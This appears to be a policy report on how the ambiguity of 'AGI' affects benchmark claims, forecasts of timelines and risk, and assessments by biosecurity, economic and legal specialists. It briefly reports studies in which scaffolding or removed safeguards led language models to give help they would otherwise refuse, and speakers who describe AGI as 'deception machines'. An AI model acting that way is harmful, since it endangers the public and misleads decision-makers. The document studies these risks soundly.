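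GPT-6 Astra was either the best model available or no better than its predecessor, depending on which tests an index included and how much each one counted. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra came first on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record on the mathematics part but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 on a different index, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Fable 5.1.

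Sometimes a developer reports no results on the tasks a definition depends on. OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard for AGI, but the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether Astra meets that standard.

A system's score can depend on the test conditions. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter because the adapter let it carry more information from one request to the next. With the standard harness, it kept only the notes it chose to write down. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning and a condensed version of long conversations, so the model could build on earlier work.

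With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The comparison with human players also comes from a run with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but again only with an adapter.

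OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software. That title overstates the case, because ARC Prize describes the adapter as preserving Astra's own reasoning, not supplying solutions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter shows what the model can do with the features its maker designed for it. An assessor worried about misuse should look at the higher figure, since nobody has to run a model in its weaker set-up.

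Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how a definition combines its scores. On an invented test with ten domains, a system that scores 100 in eight domains and 0 in the other two has the same average as one that scores 80 in all ten.

| Rule | Eight domains at 100, two at 0 | All ten domains at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 80 |
| Minimum | 0 | 80 |
| At least 90 in most domains | Pass | Fail |

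Both systems have the same average, and the other two rules rank them in opposite orders. Real proposals differ in the same way. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail two completely and still meet their standard. Hendrycks and colleagues average scores across ten domains but require full marks in all of them before they call a system AGI. The minimum suits a job that needs every ability at once, while the average makes more sense if people can take over the parts the machine does badly.

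Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how reliably the definition requires it to succeed. Most benchmarks count a task as solved if the model gets it right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When models had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, scores under the lenient and strict rules differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

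These figures do not measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Even small error rates add up in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time. Few definitions of AGI mention consistency, and any that require it should apply the same standard to the human comparison group, since people make slips too.

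### One claim under six standards

Aguilera Briones examined how such choices affect the argument that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This is a reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation, and the evidence about the systems is from 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones assessed the argument under five families of definition and under a sixth position that rejects the idea of a single definition.

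Before reaching the verdicts, Aguilera Briones rated an example from each family as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test.
- **Breadth:** whether the definition fixes a wide range of domains in advance, or requires the system to cope with conditions it was not prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** whether the definition makes clear if the system must set its own goals. A definition can score high whether it requires autonomy or rules it out, but not if it is silent.
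- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the humans, or other standard, that the system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule keeps its meaning over time, so that people can still interpret old results after a revision.

| Family and example | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite written for the study) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
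| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that machines can replace workers |
| Levels (Google DeepMind's scale) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems are only "emerging" |
| Mental abilities (the ten-domain profile) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Learning efficiency (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |
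| No single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer yes or no |

The claim is only that the system outperforms a well-educated adult on many separate tasks, which it could do without being able to remember yesterday's conversation. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which may lead readers to picture a machine with all of that person's abilities. The ten-domain profile uses the same adult as its standard but requires the system to match the adult's whole range of abilities.

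A supporter of the claim can reply that a system able to handle the bulk of an educated adult's job shouldn't also need a human kind of memory or a talent for odd puzzles, as the stricter families of definitions require. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another. People should make that argument openly rather than leave the definition unstated.

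Alongside the ratings, an audit records who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. The audit does not score these answers, because an interested party can still write a good definition. OpenAI wrote its charter definition but named no certifier or route of appeal, and has not disclosed how it would revise the wording. The ten-domain profile comes from a theory that predates the debate about AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests, chose the weights and graded the models themselves. ARC Prize runs a non-profit competition that is open to the public, but its puzzle designers also decide when to replace the puzzles.

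The audit can be checked against documents, but the ratings are one person's judgement. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and says that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The composite for task performance, which gets the worst ratings in the table, is especially open to doubt because no researcher or company proposed it in that form. A real supporter might have specified the tasks and the humans more carefully. The ratings measure how well a definition can settle a public dispute. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger early protection could reasonably allow more false alarms, so risk assessors should not adopt the ratings unchanged.

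### Could more evidence end the dispute?

Aguilera Briones's verdict relied on the 24% top score from the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which is now out of date. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. ARC Prize still did not declare that AGI had arrived. It had already given its warning about top scores when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but not proof, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Both said in advance what would and would not persuade them, ARC Prize for its puzzles and Marcus in his ten tasks with Brundage, which weakens any accusation that they changed their criteria after seeing the results.

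The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that certain concepts in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested", meaning that competent users will always disagree about how to apply them, however much evidence they have. "Democracy" is a standard example. Two people may agree about how a country's elections, courts and newspapers work but disagree about whether it is a democracy, because calling a country a democracy praises it as well as describing it, and they weigh these institutions differently.

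Aguilera Briones finds several of the same features in "intelligence". The word expresses approval, covers many abilities and is open to revision when new cases appear. Gallie also required rival users of a concept to recognise a common example from which it derives. The human mind is an obvious candidate for that example in the case of AGI, but people disagree about which part of it matters, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the term meets this condition. The partial fit supports only the modest prediction that evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute by itself.

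People disagree most about systems like Astra, which are very strong in some areas and weak or untested in others. Everyone agrees that a pocket calculator is not AGI. At the other extreme, a machine that learned faster than any person, did every job better, worked in unfamiliar kitchens and hardly ever failed would satisfy almost every definition that measures ability, so the choice between them would no longer matter much. But risk assessors have to judge systems like Astra now, so the prospect of agreement about more capable systems later does not help them much.

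Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical argument that generality always depends on a choice of tasks. In this account, "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement until the speaker names a family of tasks, a measure of performance, a budget of resources such as time and computing power, and a distribution μ, which gives the probability of drawing each task. The generality of a system A with budget B is then its expected performance:

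G_μ(A; B) = E_(τ∼μ)[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here τ is a task drawn from μ, and Π is the system's performance on it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on every desk task and 0.10 on every physical task. If 90% of the tasks are desk tasks, its generality is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. If half are physical, its generality is 0.525. With a pass mark of 0.8, the same system is general under the first distribution but not under the second.

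Majumdar also offers a stricter measure, the score a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. If that share is 5%, the same system scores only 0.10 even when 90% of the tasks are desk work, because it does badly on the other 10%. Comparing a system with humans does not remove the problem. Human abilities are also adapted to a particular way of life, which is why people are good at conversation and bad at arithmetic with large numbers.

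Two of Majumdar's other results are less alarming than they sound. First, a system can lose its status as AGI after an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution, if the change brings in tasks on which its performance collapses. If the status depends on an average score, this can only happen close to the pass mark, since moving 1% of the probability to other tasks changes the average by at most 0.01. Second, no computer program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The same kind of theorem applies to most questions about what software will do, but engineers still learn a lot by testing particular programs under stated conditions.

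A natural reply to the whole argument is that ordinary scientific terms also depend on chosen conditions, which scientists settled by convention. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres, but boiling points are still meaningful because chemists state the pressure. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. On this view, settling what counts as AGI requires a committee more than a theory. The reply does answer Majumdar, whose argument shows that a claim of AGI must state its conditions but doesn't show that such claims can't be true.

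The comparison with astronomy is less convincing as a prediction that a convention will settle what counts as AGI. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "intelligence" does not work in AI as "mass" or "charge" does in physics, because its meaning depends on context and changes as new systems appear. People who disagree about current models are often judging different things, such as performance, reasoning or efficiency, and Nguyen suggests that using separate words for them would make the debates more precise. Astronomers also had a recognised body to vote on a definition, and the result had few financial or legal consequences. Laboratories, governments and researchers have no such body for AGI. If they created one, it could decide which systems may be called AGI, but a biosecurity specialist would still have to find out whether a particular system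 can help someone make a pathogen.

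## How much disagreement over timelines and risk comes from definitions?

Unlike people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI, forecasters have no test results to look at yet, so a difference in wording can easily look like a difference of opinion. The largest survey of AI researchers gives an idea of how much wording can matter.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In it, 1,714 respondents forecast when machines would be able to outperform people at every task (HLMI), and 774 forecast when machines would be able to do so in every occupation (full automation of labour). Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation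 by 2116, 69 years later.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To find these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Other writers often call the dates medians, but neither is the respondents' middle answer.

The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left to automate. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And only the respondents asked about full automation were first asked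 to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer two more guesses. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have taken full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers, despite the instruction. The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated give little support to the first guess. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in science, and none of the five most common categories was mainly manual labour.

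The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. With the same definition of HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. A better definition of HLMI would not remove this framing effect.

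The questions about risk had a similar problem. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The different wording presumably brought different scenarios to mind.

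### What newer forecasts are about

Researchers gave the 2023 dates before the models discussed in this report existed, and expectations were already changing quickly. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date for HLMI had been 2060. A comparison like this is still informative because the wording stayed the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest large expert survey. It draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regularly surveyed group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional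 at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a date of 2047. The experts' 2050 is not directly comparable with the 2047 from the older survey, so the similar dates don't show that little has changed. The definitions and the respondents differ, and the 2050 date is conditional on AGI happening. An expert who holds both median views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and reaches 50% some time between then and 2065. Precise definitions are also easy to misstate. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes the system as one that beats "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th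 percentile.

Other groups give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI among people who had entered its forecasting survey for 2025. "HLMI" here covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to wire a house. The respondents were also a different group, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site needs a question it can eventually settle, which tends to make the target narrower and easier than most definitions of AGI.

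| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that a system meets the non-physical work standard | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | A system meets the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
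| Forecasters in the AI Futures Project survey | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The dates in the table span 86 years. We can't tell how much of that spread comes from the middle column, because the forecasters, the year they were asked and the question format also change from row to row.

### Existing, in use, and changing society

Sarma and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from mixing up three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed once widely used products or workflows include it. It begins to transform society when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

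AI researchers usually forecast the first stage, while economists usually forecast the third. In the RAND report's example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right. A laboratory might build the system in 2030, sell it in 2032, and then wait while hospitals change their procedures, insurers work out who is liable and firms reorganise around it. The researcher and the economist might agree on every step of this sequence.

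The time between the stages is uncertain. When American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment. So two people can agree on when the first stage will arrive and still have a real disagreement about the third.

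The RAND report also pairs a forecast with the wrong definition. Its chapter on forecasting methods contrasts full automation of labour with machines that match an ordinary person in most professions, and attributes the 69-year gap to this contrast. The second definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The 2047 date belongs to the much harder standard of *every* task, done better and more cheaply. A reader who trusted the sentence would think that researchers expected machines only to match an ordinary person in most professions by 2047. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and its researchers checked the citations, but such a check may not catch a wrong definition next to a correct citation.

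### Two experts who agree and sound as if they don't

Wording affects estimates of risk as well as dates. Two hypothetical experts, Ana and Ben, have exactly the same beliefs. Both think the best AI in 2035 will be in one of three states, and they agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 given each state.

| Best AI in 2035 | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to total risk |
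|---|---|---|---|
| A useful assistant | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Does most office work as well as a typical employee | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Outperforms the best experts at almost everything | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **6.4%** |

Ana calls a system AGI once it can do most office work. Ben reserves the term for systems that outperform the best experts. An interviewer asks each for P(AGI by 2035) and P(catastrophe given AGI).

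Ana counts the last two states as AGI, so she puts its probability at 60%. Those states contribute 6 percentage points of risk, which makes her chance of catastrophe given AGI 6/60, or 10%. Ben counts only the last state, and his answers are 20% for AGI and 20% for catastrophe given AGI. In the interviewer's notes, Ana expects AGI soon and is fairly relaxed about it, while Ben doubts that it will come soon but considers it twice as dangerous.

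The total risk is the same for both. It has two parts, one for the worlds with AGI and one for the worlds without it:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe given no AGI)

- **Ana:** 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064
- **Ben:** 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.064

Ben puts the risk without AGI at 3% and Ana puts it at 1%, because his "no AGI" cases include the capable office systems. Leaving out the second part of the formula gives 6% for Ana and 4% for Ben, which makes them appear to disagree when they don't.

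Combining numbers from different people causes larger errors. Suppose the interviewer trusts Ana, a computer scientist, on when AGI will arrive and Ben, a security specialist, on how dangerous it would be. Multiplying her 60% by his 20% gives 12%, almost twice the risk that either of them believes in. The opposite combination, his 20% and her 10%, gives 2%. The 12% is too high because it applies Ben's figure for the most capable systems to office systems too, which both experts consider a quarter as dangerous.

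Published surveys make this mistake easy. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to judge its long-run effects, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Multiplying this by LEAP's 80% would not give a valid 4% risk for this century, because LEAP's AGI need not do any physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI must do everything more cheaply than people. The 5% also has no time limit.

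### Disagreement that remains when the question is fixed

Forecasters can disagree widely about AI risk even when they share precise definitions of the outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the probability of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Participants made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams over several months. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

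The two sides in the tournament may not have engaged closely enough with each other, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people already known to disagree and had them look for the reasons. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a "concerned" group, all experts in the field, and a "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters. Over the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

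Both sides expected AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median forecasts of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. Answering one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

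The groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question. When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and counted major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' on the narrow question but only a third higher on the broad one. Any report of how far experts disagree about "AI risk" therefore has to specify the outcome and the period. The sample was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how divided the whole field is.

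LEAP surveyed a larger group. Its panel had 339 experts at its launch in November 2025, and 277 experts answered the survey reported in *Wave 2* (2025). They estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. "Substantially assist" is open to some interpretation, but probably not enough to explain a spread this wide. Events can also settle this kind of disagreement. Only a year after the survey, OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list.

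Questions with numerical answers leave even less room for differing definitions. In the 2026 survey, panellists forecast results on a benchmark run by the research group METR, which measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, in hours of expert human work. The median forecast for the longest task a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. A new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The groups disagreed more about when a model would complete eight-hour tasks. Superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

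The same survey shows that individuals change their minds slowly. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved, although they had not been trying to persuade each other. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

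### Has anyone measured the share?

The closest thing to a measurement comes from economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave 69 economists written descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The economists judged how likely each scenario was to be the best match for the real world, and forecast economic growth both overall and in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues then pooled the forecasts and split their variance, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. For annual growth in 2030 the result was:

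| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread reflects each economist's stated uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. Of the disagreement, 98% (16.1 out of 16.4) is about what AI would do to the economy at a given level of capability, rather than how capable AI will be. The same holds for their forecasts of employment and wealth inequality.

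*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the huge range of published growth forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. The survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) makes this popular explanation less convincing, because economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress (61% and 62%). The explanation may still hold for the most extreme forecasts, since Karger and colleagues admit that their sample may not include the people in the industry who expect the fastest progress.

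However, the 16.1% does not fully separate real disagreement from differences in definition. Each scenario combines research, coding, creative work and robotics, and two economists who choose "rapid" may be thinking of different mixtures. If so, some apparent disagreement about economics is actually about what the scenario means. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because the economists' written reasons suggest that they read the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

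*Why They Disagree*, a study from the business school INSEAD, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones in arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast. It finds that the dispute about existential risk rests mainly on causal premises, which concern how one thing would lead to another. This fits the adversarial collaboration, where both sides expected powerful AI but disagreed about its consequences. However, the study only classifies arguments and does not measure how many years or percentage points of disagreement each category accounts for.

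Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, and nobody else appears to have done so for AGI. Researchers could measure this directly by randomly assigning different definitions to otherwise similar forecasters, keeping the format the same, and comparing how much forecasts differ between definitions with how much they differ among people given the same one.

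Definitions probably account for much of the spread in published AGI dates, because the targets range from office tasks to every human occupation. They account for much less of the disagreement over extinction risk. Forecasters who shared a definition still differed by a factor of eight in the tournament and by a factor of more than a hundred in the adversarial collaboration.

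## What does an undefined term cost experts from other fields?

AI researchers who hear "AGI" without a definition can rely on their own idea of what it means, formed over years of work with models. A virologist, labour economist or lawyer whom a government asks for help usually has no such idea. These specialists know what they need to find out about any new technology before judging its dangers, but the term "AGI" gives them very little of that information.

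### A laboratory step, a price and a decision-maker

Biosecurity specialists try to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms. When they assess an AI system, they look closely at "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the system than without it. Uplift depends on the step at which the person needs help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice who wants to make a virus has a 90% chance of planning the work correctly, a 50% chance of then obtaining the materials, and a 5% chance of then succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.25%. A system that guarantees correct planning raises this only to 2.5%, whereas one that doubles the success rate in the laboratory raises it to 4.5%. A specialist who hears only that "AGI" is coming can't tell which of these to calculate.

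How much real AI systems help depends on the task, the user and the software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evaluations in which AI assistance varied between stages of weapons development. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, while novices still lack hands-on skill. Software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, and can lead it to give help that it would not give on its own.

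Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in cells. The novices received all the materials but little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

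| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of the virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results come to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Newer models may also help more. But the safety report also cites a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the tested experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology protocols. A model can apparently give expert advice without enabling a beginner to carry it out, and a definition of AGI that refers to "expert-level" knowledge covers only the ability to give the advice.

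Biosecurity specialists can connect a capability to a risk once a question names it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median of 1.25% for a further scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates may be wrong, but a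 government can act on them because they point to particular safeguards.

A labour economist needs to know which tasks a system can do and at what price. If a task costs an employer $40 in wages and a system does it equally well for $200, nobody loses a job, but if the system does it for $4, most employers will at least consider using it. Both systems could be AGI under a definition based on ability. The LEAP panel's definition mentions price, but it allows a system to cost five times as much as the human labour, so the $200 system would still pass.

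Economists' estimates of how AI will affect productivity vary widely with the technology they have in mind. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu concludes that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Anton Korinek models an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. The two results are compatible because Acemoglu and Korinek are studying different technologies.

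In their own survey, Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by describing what AI could do in 2030. In the slow scenario, for instance, it can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses every freelance software engineer. An ability counted only if an AI system had it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. (A footnote in the same paper explains "AGI" as AI that outperforms the vast majority of workers, and mentions no price.)

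With this description, the economists could answer. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario was that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. They were still very uncertain, but now about the economy, which they are qualified to judge. Karger and colleagues report in a summary of the study that the economists' 80% range for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

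Lawyers are used to vague words. Courts regularly decide what counts as "reasonable", and they can do so because everyone knows which court decides, the parties bring evidence, and earlier rulings narrow the meaning. "AGI" has no such history. If a contract or statute imposes a duty once a company has achieved AGI, a lawyer needs to know who decides that it has, who has to prove it, and whether anyone can appeal. The company's board, a regulator and a panel of scientists might all reach different verdicts on the same model. Without answers to these questions, the lawyer can't tell a client whether the duty applies today or estimate how likely a court is to enforce it.

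In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) explains that legal frameworks need fixed definitions to establish rights and obligations, but the meaning of AGI changes with the speaker's perspective. Doker calls AGI a "wicked problem", the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's term for a problem with no agreed formulation and no clear point at which it is solved. Doker recommends flexible rules that regulators keep revising. That may be sensible, but a company still has to know whether the current version applies to it.

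Doker also writes that experts in AGI research understand the technical thresholds for general intelligence, while people outside the field often mistake advanced narrow systems for AGI. This overstates the experts' understanding. They could not agree on whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, so a lawyer who asked them would get several answers.

### Three descriptions of AGI at one meeting

On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, which works on science and security policy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, held a roundtable on AGI in the US Capitol. About 80 people attended from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that the panellists broadly agreed that the term's ambiguity makes it harder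 for policymakers to assess risks and design responses.

The speakers themselves described AGI in three ways:

- **Scalable mental labour:** the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by the available computing power.
- **"Deception machines":** systems that surround governments and armies with a permanent "fog of war" of unreliable information.
- **Automated automation:** a system that greatly speeds up AI research and development itself.

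The Federation calls these descriptions complementary, and a single system could fit all of them, but a system could also be excellent at deception and mediocre at programming. Each description also requires different experts and tests. An economist could study the millions of programmers, but an intelligence analyst or a psychologist would know more about deception, and the speed of AI research is hard to assess without a laboratory's internal records.

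The participants had received a definition beforehand, but that was evidently not enough to make them use it. A briefing paper by Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation, describes AGI as systems that can do the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research, at least as well as a skilled human. Two of the speakers' descriptions overlap with this definition, but it does not include deception.

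The biological part of the discussion shows how an undefined term hinders specialists. Speakers warned that AI could let non-experts do work that has traditionally required extensive training, and they attributed the danger to faster research in general rather than to any particular tool. Their warning is a good reason to invite biosecurity specialists to the next meeting, but the specialists couldn't learn from it which step of the work would become easier.

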